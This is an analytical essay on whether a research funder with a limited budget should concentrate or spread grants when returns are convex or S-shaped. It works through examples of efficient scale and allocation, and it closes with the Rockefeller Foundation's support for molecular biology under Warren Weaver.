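# Concentrating or spreading research funding when returns are convex

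## The funding choice and the returns curve

A research funder with a limited budget has to decide which research agendas to support and how much to give each. A research agenda is a line of work with its own questions and methods, which one or several groups may pursue. The more the funder gives to each agenda, the fewer it can support. Suppose it has $30 million and thirty candidate agendas. It could give every agenda $1 million, or give $10 million to each of three and nothing to the rest.

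Real funders make both large and small grants, including in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

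### The shapes of a returns curve

Whether concentrating or spreading the money buys more useful research depends on each agenda's returns curve, which gives the value of the agenda's results as a function of the total spent on it by all funders. If other funders have already put $9 million into an agenda, a new funder considering a $1 million grant needs to know how much value the tenth million would add.

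The marginal return is the extra value from the next dollar. It is the slope of the curve at a given level of funding (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, 2017). The average return is total value divided by total money spent. Research results have no natural unit, but suppose we could score them in points.

Returns are convex when marginal returns rise as funding grows. For example, an agenda with convex returns might yield 1 point from its first million dollars, 3 from its second and 5 from its third. Returns are concave when marginal returns fall, as in an agenda that yields 5 points from its first million, 3 from its second and 1 from its third. After $3 million, both agendas have produced 9 points, an average of 3 points per million. But if the pattern holds, the fourth million will yield more than 5 points in the convex agenda and less than 1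 in the concave one.

Many agendas plausibly combine the two. Returns are S-shaped when they are convex at low funding and concave at high funding, as in this invented case:

| Total spent ($ million) | Points from the latest million | Total points | Average points per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 17 | 3.40 |
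| 6 | 3 | 20 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 2 | 22 | 3.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 23 | 2.88 |

Marginal returns stop rising at $4 million, the threshold that science-policy writers often call critical mass. The average return peaks at $5 million, the efficient scale. The fifth million brings fewer points than the fourth, but its 4 points still exceed the average so far (3.25) and so raise it. The sixth million brings 3 points, which is below the average, and so lowers it. *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) includes a worked example in which average returns also peak after marginal returns. Marginal returns peak at about 0.61 of the sum that buys the full benefit, and average returns at about 0.82.

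If thirty identical agendas have concave returns curves, thirty equal grants would produce the most. If the curves stay convex up to $10 million, the three large grants would produce more than the thirty small ones. If the curves are S-shaped, the better choice depends on where the threshold lies.

Nobody observes such a curve directly. The Centre for Effective Altruism distinguishes an organisation's "true returns", which are hidden, from the simplified functions that donors use to approximate them. These functions are usually concave. One is based on a rough intuition of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. In a footnote on the same page, the Centre acknowledges that true returns often rise over some intervals, and claims only that returns generally fall in expectation. Both can be true because a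 donor who does not know where the threshold lies has to average over many possible curves, and the average is smoother than any one of them.

### What makes early returns convex

The simplest source of convexity is a fixed cost, money that funders must spend before an agenda produces anything. It might pay for an instrument, or for the year in which a new team recruits and learns the subject. Suppose the fixed cost is $2 million and each million after that yields 4 points. The average return is then 1.33 points per million at $3 million of funding and 3.2 at $10 million, because the larger grant spreads the fixed cost over more work. The marginal return stays at 4 points per million throughout that range.

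Bobtcheff and colleagues think the S shape is common in research and development. They write that $100,000 has virtually no chance of producing a sophisticated new invention. Their main evidence is a 1983 study by the economist F. M. Scherer of 4,274 lines of business within firms. In that study, the probability of obtaining any patent followed an S-shaped curve as research spending rose. This evidence is suggestive at best for research agendas, because a probability cannot exceed one, so the curve has to flatten at the top whatever the science is like. The measure also counts a business with one patent the same as a business with fifty.

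Researchers can also make each other more productive. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, argue that interactions between the members of a group matter more to its quality than the members' individual strengths do. In their model a group of *N* people has a strength of

*Na* + ½*N*(*N* − 1)*b*

where *a* is the average strength of an individual, *b* is the average strength of the interaction between two colleagues, and ½*N*(*N* − 1) is the number of pairs. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 1, a group of five has a strength of 60 and a group of ten has 145. Doubling the staff has more than doubled the output, because the number of pairs has gone from 10 to 45.

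The effect runs out once a group is too big for everyone to keep in touch with everyone else and tends to split into subgroups. In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche (2011) estimated that size from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, a national review that scored the work of university departments. They put it at roughly 17 people for statistics and operational research, with a wide margin of error, and about 12 for applied mathematics. Quality per head rose steadily up to that size, with no sudden jump. They call half that size the lower critical mass and consider groups below it vulnerable.

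The estimate for statistics rests on 30 submissions, one of which was dropped as an outlier, and the data do not clearly show that the slope changes at the supposed breaking point. Data from a single point in time also cannot show that size produces quality, because good departments attract students, money and staff, which help them grow.

Shared tools work similarly to fixed costs. A dataset or a piece of software costs about the same to build whether one group uses it or ten, so each extra group on an agenda gets more out of what the others have already paid for. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a review of 92 papers, reports that efficiency arguments for concentration are mostly about critical mass and economies of scale, including pooling equipment and expertise for projects that would otherwise be impossible. *Increasing returns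 to marginal effort are common* (habryka, 2025), which the head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure wrote to his staff about their own effort, points out that software users can move all at once to the better of two products, so most of the effort that went into the second-best may be wasted. In research in general, less of the runner-up's effort is lost, because others can still use its findings.

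### What makes later returns concave

Funders and researchers with any judgement start with the most tractable problems and the strongest applicants, so later money goes to less promising ones. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats diminishing returns as the norm for this reason.

Owen Cotton-Barratt describes what he calls the law of logarithmic returns in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He argues that in a field with many dissimilar problems, each doubling of funding adds about the same amount of progress. Going from $10 million to $20 million, for example, would add about as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. The law fits drug research in the United States, where approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady pace while resources grew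 exponentially, though he concedes that other causes may be at work.

It is less clear how well this applies to the first million in funding. A logarithmic curve cannot describe funding near zero, where it falls without limit, and Cotton-Barratt says his theoretical argument does not hold at the very start of a field. However, he cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in young ones. A square-root relation is still concave, since four times the input gives only twice the output. The study therefore shows no sign of convexity even in young fields, but counting notable contributors is a crude way to measure progress.

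Growth also has a drawback, because the interactions between colleagues that raise output in Kenna and Berche's model take time. habryka works through a case in which every member of the team spends thirty minutes a week keeping up with each new employee. The eightieth employee then adds 40 hours of work a week but takes up 40 hours of other people's time. Organisations respond by dividing into departments, which reduces the time spent keeping up but creates other problems.

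Some philosophers criticize the assumption that returns diminish. Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* takes up the complaint that effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) neglect large-scale institutional change. It directs this complaint at their working assumptions, including diminishing marginal returns. A researcher who assumes that returns diminish from the first dollar will miss any project that is poor value at $1 million but good value at $10 million.

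### Four levels of concentration

A funder can concentrate most of its budget on one field, one agenda within a field, one organisation, or one laboratory or team. These choices are largely independent. For example, a funder that pays ten university laboratories to work on the same agenda has concentrated its funding on one agenda but spread it across laboratories.

Recent grants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, show two other combinations. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has awarded $160 million to one new nonprofit, Resolution, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, all of which could fail, so the money is concentrated in one organisation but spread across research agendas. The Alignment Project also keeps to a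 single field, but UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it was funding 60 separate projects.

The returns curve can have a different shape for a single organisation than for a whole field. For example, ten organisations might each need $1 million to produce anything, so each has a sharp threshold. But if the best would produce 10 units of output with that money, the next 9, the next 8 and so on, a funder who starts with the best gets 10 units for $1 million, 19 for $2 million and 27 for $3 million. Each extra million adds less, so the field as a whole has concave returns. 80,000 Hours draws the same distinction, saying that increasing returns seem more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas.

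Some of the dispute over concentration therefore arises because people have different levels in mind. Aagaard and colleagues reviewed the literature on individual researchers and groups, but not on institutions, disciplines or countries. Their conclusions are relevant to whether one laboratory should hold five grants, but much less so to whether a funder should back three agendas or thirty, since it could back three through many small laboratories. Madsen and Aagaard accordingly treat researchers and topics separately in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*.

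### Three positions

Advocates of concentration hold that most agendas achieve little below a certain size, so a funder should bring a few up to that size and leave the rest unfunded. Advocates of spreading hold that nobody can tell in advance which agenda will succeed, so a funder should support many independent attempts. Advocates of deciding in stages would start with modest grants, then increase or end them as results come in.

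Much of their disagreement is factual. If $1 million is already enough to get a typical agenda past its threshold, the case for concentration is much weaker. That may well be true of work that needs few resources, since Kenna and Berche put the lower critical mass in pure mathematics at two people or fewer. It is less likely to be true of work that needs a lot of computing power. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, that need is part of Resolution's argument for a large organisation. Studies of grant and group size can help answer this question if they measure the kind of output the funder wants.

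The three camps also differ over how well funders can choose. Real candidates are not equally promising, and a funder that can reliably pick the best three of thirty gives up little by dropping the others. A funder that cannot will put $10 million into a mistake where one that spread its money would have put $1 million. Backing rival agendas also protects a funder well if they rest on different assumptions, but poorly if they would all fail for the same reason.

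How well deciding in stages works depends on how much the funder can learn from a small grant. Below the threshold, a good agenda and a bad one may both produce almost nothing. If so, the funder cannot distinguish them with a $1 million trial, and a larger trial takes money and time that the funder may not have.

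## The case for concentrating a limited budget

The argument for concentrating is easiest to follow when the funder knows every agenda's returns curve. The choice is then a problem in mathematics. Write *x*ᵢ for the money that goes to agenda *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) for the value of the results it buys. A funder with a budget of *B* wants to

maximise *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ = *B*

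and no grant is negative. Adding up the values assumes that a success in one agenda is worth just as much when another has also succeeded, which would be wrong if the field needed only one success. Suppose also, for now, that no other funder supports these agendas.

### How the shape of the curve decides the split

When returns are concave, a funder can raise the total by moving money from an agenda with a lower marginal return to one with a higher marginal return. Each transfer narrows the gap between them, so at the best allocation every funded agenda has the same marginal return. For example, if a strong agenda yields 3√*x* points from *x* million dollars and a weaker one yields √*x*, a funder with $10 million should give them $9 million and $1 million, for a total of 10 points. Giving everything to the strong agenda yields about 9.5 points, and an equal split yields about 8.9.

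Even when returns are concave, a funder should give nothing to a weak agenda if its first dollar would add less than a strong agenda's last. Economists call this a corner solution. With concave returns, it arises only because some agendas are better than others.

When returns are convex, moving a dollar from one agenda to another raises the marginal return where it arrives, so the reason to move the next dollar is even stronger, and this continues until one agenda has everything. Suppose $*x* million yields *x*² points in either of two agendas. Giving $5 million to each produces 50 points, while giving $10 million to one produces 100. A funder who looks for equal marginal returns would stop at the even split, even though it produces fewer points than any other split.

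S-shaped returns combine the two cases, since they are convex below a threshold and concave above it. If a funder supports two agendas that are both below their thresholds, moving money from one to the other would raise the total return. The best allocation therefore has at most one funded agenda below its threshold. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, found this pattern in a simulated auction of 36 goods, where the chance of winning each good followed an S-shaped curve as the bid rose. For nearly every good, the best bid was either zero or large enough to reach the concave part of the curve.

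### Deriving the efficient scale

The transfer argument shows that a funder should take agendas past their thresholds, but it does not show how far. For that, the funder needs the efficient scale, where the average return *f*(*x*)/*x* is highest. The slope of the average return is

[*x* *f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)] / *x*²

where *f*′(*x*) is the marginal return. This slope is zero when *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*x*, so at the efficient scale the marginal return equals the average return. On a graph, it is the point where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve. As in the earlier table, it lies above the threshold.

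A grant earns its highest average return, *a* per dollar, at the efficient scale, *e*, so a budget of *B* cannot return more than *a* × *B* in total. If the agendas are identical, the funder reaches that limit only by giving exactly *e* to each agenda it funds, so it should fund about *B* / *e* agendas. When *B* / *e* is not a whole number, the funder can compare the whole numbers on either side. The rule applies only if there are enough agendas to fund. A funder with $100 million, an efficient scale of $10 million and only four candidates should fund all four well beyond their efficient scale.

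A budget smaller than the efficient scale should go to one agenda, as Bobtcheff and colleagues show in a short proof in a 2007 draft of their paper. The average return rises with spending up to the efficient scale, so each part of a divided budget earns less per dollar than the whole would have earned in the same agenda. The result holds even when agendas differ, as long as the budget is below the smallest of their efficient scales. The money should then go to whichever agenda would produce the most with it.

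### The $30 million example

Return to the funder with $30 million and thirty identical agendas, and suppose each has the S-shaped returns curve

*f*(*x*) = *x*² / (100 + *x*²)

where *x* is in millions of dollars. The value rises from 0 towards 1, which represents everything the agenda could achieve. The marginal return is 200*x*/(100 + *x*²)², which peaks at about $5.8 million, the threshold. The average return is *x*/(100 + *x*²), which peaks at $10 million. At that efficient scale an agenda achieves half of its potential, or 0.05 per million dollars. The rule of thumb is to fund 30/10 = 3 agendas.

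| Agendas funded | Grant to each ($ million) | Value from each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

No split, equal or unequal, can do better than three grants of $10 million, because the limit is 0.05 × 30 = 1.50. Those three grants produce five times as much as thirty grants of $1 million and two-thirds more than a single grant of $30 million. The case for concentrating is therefore a case for funding agendas at their efficient scale, which may be much less than the whole budget.

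Small mistakes reduce the total only slightly here. Funding two agendas loses 8% of the best total, and funding four loses 4%. The loss on this curve depends on the ratio of grant size to the efficient scale. Grants three times too large or too small lose 40%, and grants ten times too large or too small lose about 80%. A funder who did not know whether the threshold was $2 million or $20 million could easily make a tenfold error.

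### When a growing budget should cover another agenda

On the same curve, funding one agenda returns more than splitting the budget equally between two until *f*(*B*) = 2*f*(*B*/2), which occurs at *B*² = 200, or about $14.1 million. In general, a funder should move from *k* agendas to *k* + 1 when the budget reaches 10√(*k*(*k* + 1)) million dollars. The funder should therefore add a third agenda at about $24.5 million and a fourth at about $34.6 million.

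Bobtcheff and colleagues studied such cutoffs for S-shaped curves in general. They show that, for two identical projects, a small budget should go entirely to one and a large budget should be split equally. For budgets in between, the best split depends on how quickly marginal returns fall after the threshold compared with how quickly they rose before it. If the fall mirrors the rise, the funder should switch from one project to two equally funded ones when the budget is exactly twice the threshold. If marginal returns fall more slowly than they rose, the switch should come at a larger budget. In that case, equal splits among the funded projects are always best if the difference between the fall and the rise keeps widening. The curve in the $30 million example meets this condition, which is why its first cutoff, $14.1 million, is more than twice the threshold of $5.8 million.

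If marginal returns fall faster than they rose, an unequal split between two projects can be best. Bobtcheff and colleagues show this with a curve on which one unit of money buys a project's full benefit. With a budget of up to 1 unit, one project should get everything. Between 1 and 1.225 units, both should get money, but one should get more. Above 1.225 units, they should get equal shares. As the budget grows across the middle range, the larger grant shrinks from 1 unit to about 0.61, because the extra money and part of the existing grant do more good in the second project.

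An existing grant can also shrink as the budget grows when equal splits are best. In the $30 million example, a funder with one agenda should add a second once its budget passes $14.1 million and split the money equally, which cuts the first agenda's grant to about $7 million.

Projects that work at different scales can produce stranger results. In another of the paper's examples, the larger project needs twice as much money as the smaller one to reach the same stage and then yields 1.8 times the benefit. Suppose the smaller project's efficient scale is $10 million. Converted into dollars, the best allocations are as follows:

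| Total budget ($ million) | Best allocation |
|---|---|
| Below 15.1 | Everything to the smaller project |
| 15.1 to 16.6 | Both, with less for the smaller project as the budget grows |
| 16.6 to 21.8 | Everything to the larger project |
| 21.8 to 22.8 | Both, with less for the smaller project as the budget grows |
| Above 22.8 | Both, with more for each as the budget grows |

A funder whose budget grew from $15 million to $22 million would thus support the smaller project, drop it and then resume it. A sensible funder would not do this, because a research group that loses half its money also loses people it has trained. The model gives one allocation for each budget and leaves out the losses from stopping. The gain from switching near a cutoff is also usually small. In the $30 million example, a funder with $15 million gets 0.72 from two agendas and 0.69 from one, so even a modest loss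 from disruption would justify staying with one.

The cutoffs also matter less as the budget grows. At the $14.1 million cutoff between funding one agenda and two, the best allocation achieves about 94% of the limit of 0.05 per million dollars. At the next two cutoffs, it achieves 98% and 99%. A funder that can afford several agendas therefore gets nearly constant returns on its whole budget until it runs out of good agendas, even though the returns curve for each agenda bends sharply.

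### Agendas with different curves

When agendas differ, funding them in order of average return can fail to produce the highest total return. Suppose a funder has $10 million. One agenda needs $6 million and yields 7 points, and two others need $5 million each and yield 5 points each. None of them yields anything if it gets less than it needs. The $6 million agenda has the best average return, but funding it leaves $4 million, which is too little for either of the others. Funding the other two instead yields 10 points.

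Finding the best way to divide a budget can become very hard when there are many agendas and many restrictions on the money. Udell and Boyd prove that maximising a sum of S-shaped curves, which they call sigmoidal programming, is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their proof starts from a problem that is already known to be NP-hard, in which every variable must be 0 or 1 and together they must satisfy a set of linear equations. Udell and Boyd allow each variable to take any value between 0 and 1, but score it by *x*(*x* − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and negative in between. The highest possible total score is then zero if the original problem has a solution and below zero if it does not. A fast general method for sigmoidal programming would therefore also solve the original problem. (Their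 definition of sigmoidal includes curves that are convex throughout, such as this one.)

The proof relies on many equations, but a funder may have only one, the budget. Udell and Boyd report that a good approximation is easy to find for problems with few constraints. They replace each S-shaped curve with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. In the $30 million example, the envelope is a straight line from the origin to the efficient scale, followed by the curve itself. With only a budget constraint, the error is no larger than the biggest gap between any one curve and its envelope, however many agendas there are. In the example, that gap is about 0.07, at a grant of around $3 million, compared with a best total of 1.50.

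Their method was also fast in practice. It solved auctions with between 100 and 500 goods in an average of two rounds, and the second round only confirmed the first. A funder with thirty agendas and grants in steps of $100,000 could find the exact answer on a laptop by adding one agenda at a time and recording the best use of every possible budget, which takes fewer than 1.5 million comparisons. NP-hardness is therefore a weak objection to concentrating, though knowing the thirty curves is much harder than doing this calculation.

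Extra restrictions could make the calculation harder. A funder might have separate budgets for staff and computing power, or have to spend a minimum in each of several countries. Each rule adds a constraint, and the error bound can grow with the number of constraints.

### Money from other funders

The calculations so far assume that every agenda starts with no funding. If other funders have already spent *s*, a grant of *x* adds *f*(*s* + *x*) − *f*(*s*).

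Earlier grants from other funders can make spreading the better choice. Suppose other funders have already given $5 million to each of the thirty agendas in the example, which leaves them just below the threshold. Thirty grants of $1 million now add 1.94 in total, while three grants of $10 million add only 1.48. The earlier funders have already paid for the slow start, so each small grant funds some of the most productive work. The sixth million in each agenda adds more than six times as much as the first million did.

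A small funder can therefore do well by looking for agendas that are just short of the funding they need. If an agenda needs $10 million before it produces anything and already has $9.5 million, a grant of $500,000 secures the whole result. This works only if the other funders keep paying. If they respond to the new grant by withdrawing $500,000, the agenda is still $500,000 short. And if two small funders each fill the gap without telling each other, one of the grants is unnecessary.

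Coordination also matters when no agenda has a head start, because concentration by each funder does not guarantee a good level of concentration in the field. Suppose six funders have $5 million each and choose among identical agendas on the same curve. Each has less than the efficient scale, so acting alone, each would put all of its money into one agenda. Their combined total is 1.20 if they choose six different agendas, 0.90 if they all choose the same one, and 1.50 if they pair up on three.

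### Donors too small to move the curve

Donors whose gifts are small compared with the size of the cause have a reason to concentrate whatever the shape of the returns curve. In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that such donors should give to only one charity. He imagines a donor who plans to support both the relief charity CARE and the American Cancer Society. Learning that somebody else was giving to CARE would not give this donor a reason to switch to the cancer society, and Landsburg argues that the donor's own first gift to CARE is no better a reason.

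*The one charity theorem* shows that a donor making a small gift achieves the most by giving it all to the recipient with the highest marginal return. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so a small gift adds about its size multiplied by the marginal return. This holds even when returns are concave. In the $30 million example, a gift of $10,000 to an agenda that already has $10 million lowers its marginal return by only 0.1%. Splitting the gift would make sense only if another agenda's marginal return were within 0.1% of that agenda's.

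The argument also holds when the donor is unsure which recipient is best, as long as the donor cares only about the expected result. If Landsburg's donor is 60% confident in CARE rather than certain, the estimate of each marginal return changes, but one estimate is still the highest.

*On charities and linear utility* objects that a gift can be small compared with a charity's existing funds and still lower the marginal return enough to matter, depending on how sharply the returns curve bends. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether the gift would lower the marginal return by more than the recipient's lead over the next-best option. The post also points out that two recipients may be worth more together than separately. A theoretical agenda and an experimental one that tests its predictions might be such a pair. Another commenter replies that this rarely matters for ordinary donors,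 since $5,000 to each of two charities will hardly ever do much more good than $10,000 to the best one.

Thresholds are another possible exception. *The one charity theorem* accepts that a donor might be right to split a gift between two recipients that each need a small, known sum to reach a goal. But donors rarely know exactly how much is missing. Its example is Kickstarter, a website where projects receive money only if pledges reach a target. A backer does not know what others will pledge, so each extra dollar slightly raises the chance of success. If an agenda needs $10 million and the other contributions are equally likely to total anything between $5 million and $15 million, every dollar has a one in ten million chance of being the one that reaches the target. The expected return per dollar is then constant, even though the actual return jumps at $10 million.

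In *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, Felix Salmon worries that causes that are nobody's first choice would lose their funding if everyone took Landsburg's advice. His example is American public radio, which would go off the air because hardly any of its donors think it the most deserving recipient in the world. He also doubts that people have a fixed sum to give, because many find it easier to give $50 to each of three charities than $150 to one. The second objection hardly applies to a foundation with a set research budget. The first is more relevant, because a research agenda that every funder ranks second would get nothing. That would be a loss only if the agenda would have achieved more than the ones that were funded.

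Even if each donor concentrates their giving, overall funding can still be spread out, because donors disagree about what is best. But if they follow the same advice at the same time, they may give one recipient more than it can use well, as EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes. Donors who can see earlier gifts mostly avoid this by giving elsewhere once a recipient's marginal return has fallen. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013) accordingly limits its advice to charities with plenty of room for more funding.

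Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that donors should not spread their money just to reduce the risk of achieving nothing. He says people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare, but should aim for the highest expected benefit when choosing on behalf of others. He accepts other reasons to support several charities, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions. A $30 million funder counts as large here if $10 million can take an agenda from nothing to half of its potential, because its own grants then change the marginal returns. Landsburg's argument assumes that marginal returns are fixed, so it gives this funder no reason to concentrate. Whether the funder should do so depends on the shape of the return curves.

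## The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology is a celebrated case of a funder concentrating on one field. Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules. In 1933 the foundation turned its natural sciences programme towards this kind of work under Warren Weaver, a mathematician who had joined from the University of Wisconsin the year before. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly", but historians disagree about how much credit the foundation deserves. The case is also ambiguous evidence for concentration, because Weaver spread the money among many laboratories within the field.

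### The 1933 decision

Three Rockefeller charities gave about $44 million to the natural sciences before 1932, according to Weaver's history of the programme in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). Nearly 40% of this was for general purposes, often buildings or endowments. In grants that named a field, the physical sciences received nearly four times as much as biology.

A 1928 reorganisation of the Rockefeller charities left the foundation's new natural sciences division with about $2 million a year to cover all the sciences outside medicine, worldwide. Weaver thought this was too little to support them all, and he warned in his programme statement that the money would "lose significance through scattering". The charities had mostly looked for leading scientists and universities, but Weaver proposed choosing fields first, then the best people and institutions within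 them.

Weaver chose biology partly because physicists and chemists had developed precise instruments and methods that biologists had hardly begun to use. He also expected the physical sciences to keep advancing without special help, while the foundation judged that biology had less money than its promise warranted. This is an argument about where the next dollar would do the most good, and it would favour biology even if returns were concave. The warning about scattering is closer to an argument that there is a threshold, but Weaver did not estimate how much money a field needed.

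The Depression narrowed the programme further. The historian Kohler (1976) recounts in *The management of science* that Weaver's first proposal, from the autumn of 1932, also covered mathematics, psychology, the earth and atmosphere, and the structure of matter. Max Mason, the foundation's president, removed psychology and most of the physical science, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. The trustees also abolished grants that universities could spend on research as they chose, and trimmed fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. The yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, while the foundation still had commitments from the 1920s to pay. Kohler thinks the shortage helped Weaver by removing interests that would have distracted him.

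The trustees reviewed the programme in 1934 and asked for outside opinions. Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, feared that scientists would move into the favoured fields for the money rather than out of interest. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School and also a trustee, supported the programme but saw no evidence that large sums would bring quick results. He expected knowledge to build up over decades. Raymond Fosdick, who led the review, kept the programme but wanted the officers to choose projects more strictly.

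From 1932 through 1958, the programme awarded $88.3 million, of which $48.9 million went to experimental biology, Weaver's usual name for the work. Most of the rest went to agriculture, which the foundation took up in 1941. Excluding agriculture and virus research, experimental biology's share was between 85% and 90% (the report's dollar totals and percentages differ slightly). Weaver allowed exceptions for outstanding opportunities, such as a large cyclotron in 1940, but these took only 4% of the total.

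In 1937 the foundation moved research on hormones, nutrition and sex to its medical division, which freed Weaver to support more chemistry. A year later he coined the term "molecular biology". The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the initiative from 1933 to 1951. By then American biologists could get money from several government agencies, so the foundation cut its project support in the United States and moved more of its money to agriculture.

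### Modest grants to many laboratories

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities had instead supported many sciences at a few universities. One of them, the General Education Board, spent $12.2 million on the natural sciences in the United States. By Kohler's count, nine institutions received 98% of it, and only 1.1% was earmarked for research.

Weaver relied mainly on project grants, which paid for a planned piece of research, usually one that applied a technique from physics or chemistry to a biological problem. These averaged about $6,700 a year and typically lasted three years, for a total of about $20,000. Adjusted for consumer prices, $6,700 in 1934 is roughly $160,000 today. By the end of that year, Weaver had selected 39 projects:

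| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 16 |
| Physiology and embryology | 10 |
| Endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition | 7 |
| Genetics | 6 |

At the average rate, all 39 together would have cost only about $260,000 a year.

Kohler explains the size of these grants mostly by politics. They were large enough that the trustees did not complain about dispersal, and small enough not to look extravagant in the Depression. The foundation also got good value from them because universities paid the overheads. None of this is evidence about the efficient scale of a research project.

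Grant sizes varied more widely than the average suggests. The smallest were grants-in-aid of $100 to $1,000 for individuals. As the economy recovered in the later 1930s, the trustees began to worry about what they called "scatteration", and Weaver looked for chances to make larger grants. In his 1958 account for the Rockefeller Foundation, he refers to "hundreds" of separate decisions behind the $88.3 million. If there were fewer than a thousand, the average was above $88,000. The agricultural programme's large budgets account for part of the difference between that figure and $20,000, but $20,000 was probably typical of the mid-1930s rather than of the whole period.

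Of the $88.3 million, 62.5% paid for research in universities and other laboratories and 13.5% for fellowships. Another 16.4% paid for the foundation's own field operations in agriculture and virus research. Buildings and endowments, which had taken much of the money in the 1920s, received less than 8%. About 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture, and most of them trained abroad. Weaver thought a well-run fellowship programme was probably the safest and best use of a foundation's money.

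The foundation also helped spread new instruments. The analytical ultracentrifuge spins a liquid so fast that particles of different densities separate, which lets researchers study large molecules such as proteins. In 1936 there were two in the world, one in the Uppsala laboratory of its inventor, The Svedberg, and a copy in London. The foundation paid for a third at the University of Wisconsin and, a year later, helped Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia develop an electrical drive for the machines. By 1958 several manufacturers made ultracentrifuges, which had become standard laboratory equipment.

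Giving money in this way required expert staff. When a foundation endows a university or pays a committee to award fellowships, somebody else decides which research to support, but Weaver's officers had to judge proposals in eight disciplines themselves. They also travelled widely, looked for promising researchers and persuaded physicists and chemists to take up biological problems. Thirty-six officers worked on the programme between 1932 and 1958, so spreading the grants had a staff cost that is not included in the sums awarded.

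Towards the end, Weaver favoured longer and looser support for people with strong records. These grants ran for five or seven years and did not specify how to spend the money. Recipients could draw up to about 50% more than the yearly average in any one year, and kept whatever was left over. Weaver compared this money to mortar between bricks, because it let a laboratory offer somebody a job while waiting for a decision on a short-term grant.

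### Linus Pauling's two decades of support

The foundation's support for the chemist Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology, shows how long it was willing to wait. The support began in 1930, before Weaver arrived, when Mason, a physicist, made grants for X-ray crystallography to Pauling and two European physicists. Crystallographers work out the positions of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Mason's immediate interest was in chemistry, though he thought the method might eventually be useful in biology.

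By 1936 Weaver was citing Pauling's work as some of the best evidence that the programme had changed the direction of research. In 1938 the foundation awarded Pauling grants to study the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, according to *Molecular biology*, an entry in an online bibliography of medical history. Pauling's colleague Robert Corey and others measured the shapes of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and of short amino acid chains. Pauling and Corey used these measurements to derive the alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, which they published in 1951.

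James Watson and Francis Crick drew on the helix, among other ideas, when they worked out the structure of DNA, the molecule that carries genetic information, in 1953. They also relied on X-ray images from Maurice Wilkins, Rosalind Franklin and their colleagues at King's College London, where the foundation supported John Randall's group. The foundation also funded William Astbury, who had done pioneering X-ray work on protein fibres at Leeds. The discovery thus drew on several separately funded laboratories, which fits Weaver's practice of spreading money within a field. Edsall's guess that important results would take decades was about right.

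### The dispute over credit

*A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* counts 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, of which 15 went to people the foundation had funded. On average, it had begun to fund them more than 19 years before they won.

This is less impressive if the foundation was funding most of the promising people. Weaver wrote that it had some association with nearly every advance he described. If it supported five out of every six scientists with a serious chance of a prize, we would expect about 15 of the 18 winners to be grantees even if its money had made no difference. The 19-year lead is better evidence that the officers found good people early, though anyone who gives out 1,400 fellowships will find some future winners. To judge the officers' skill, we would also need to know how many grantees achieved little.

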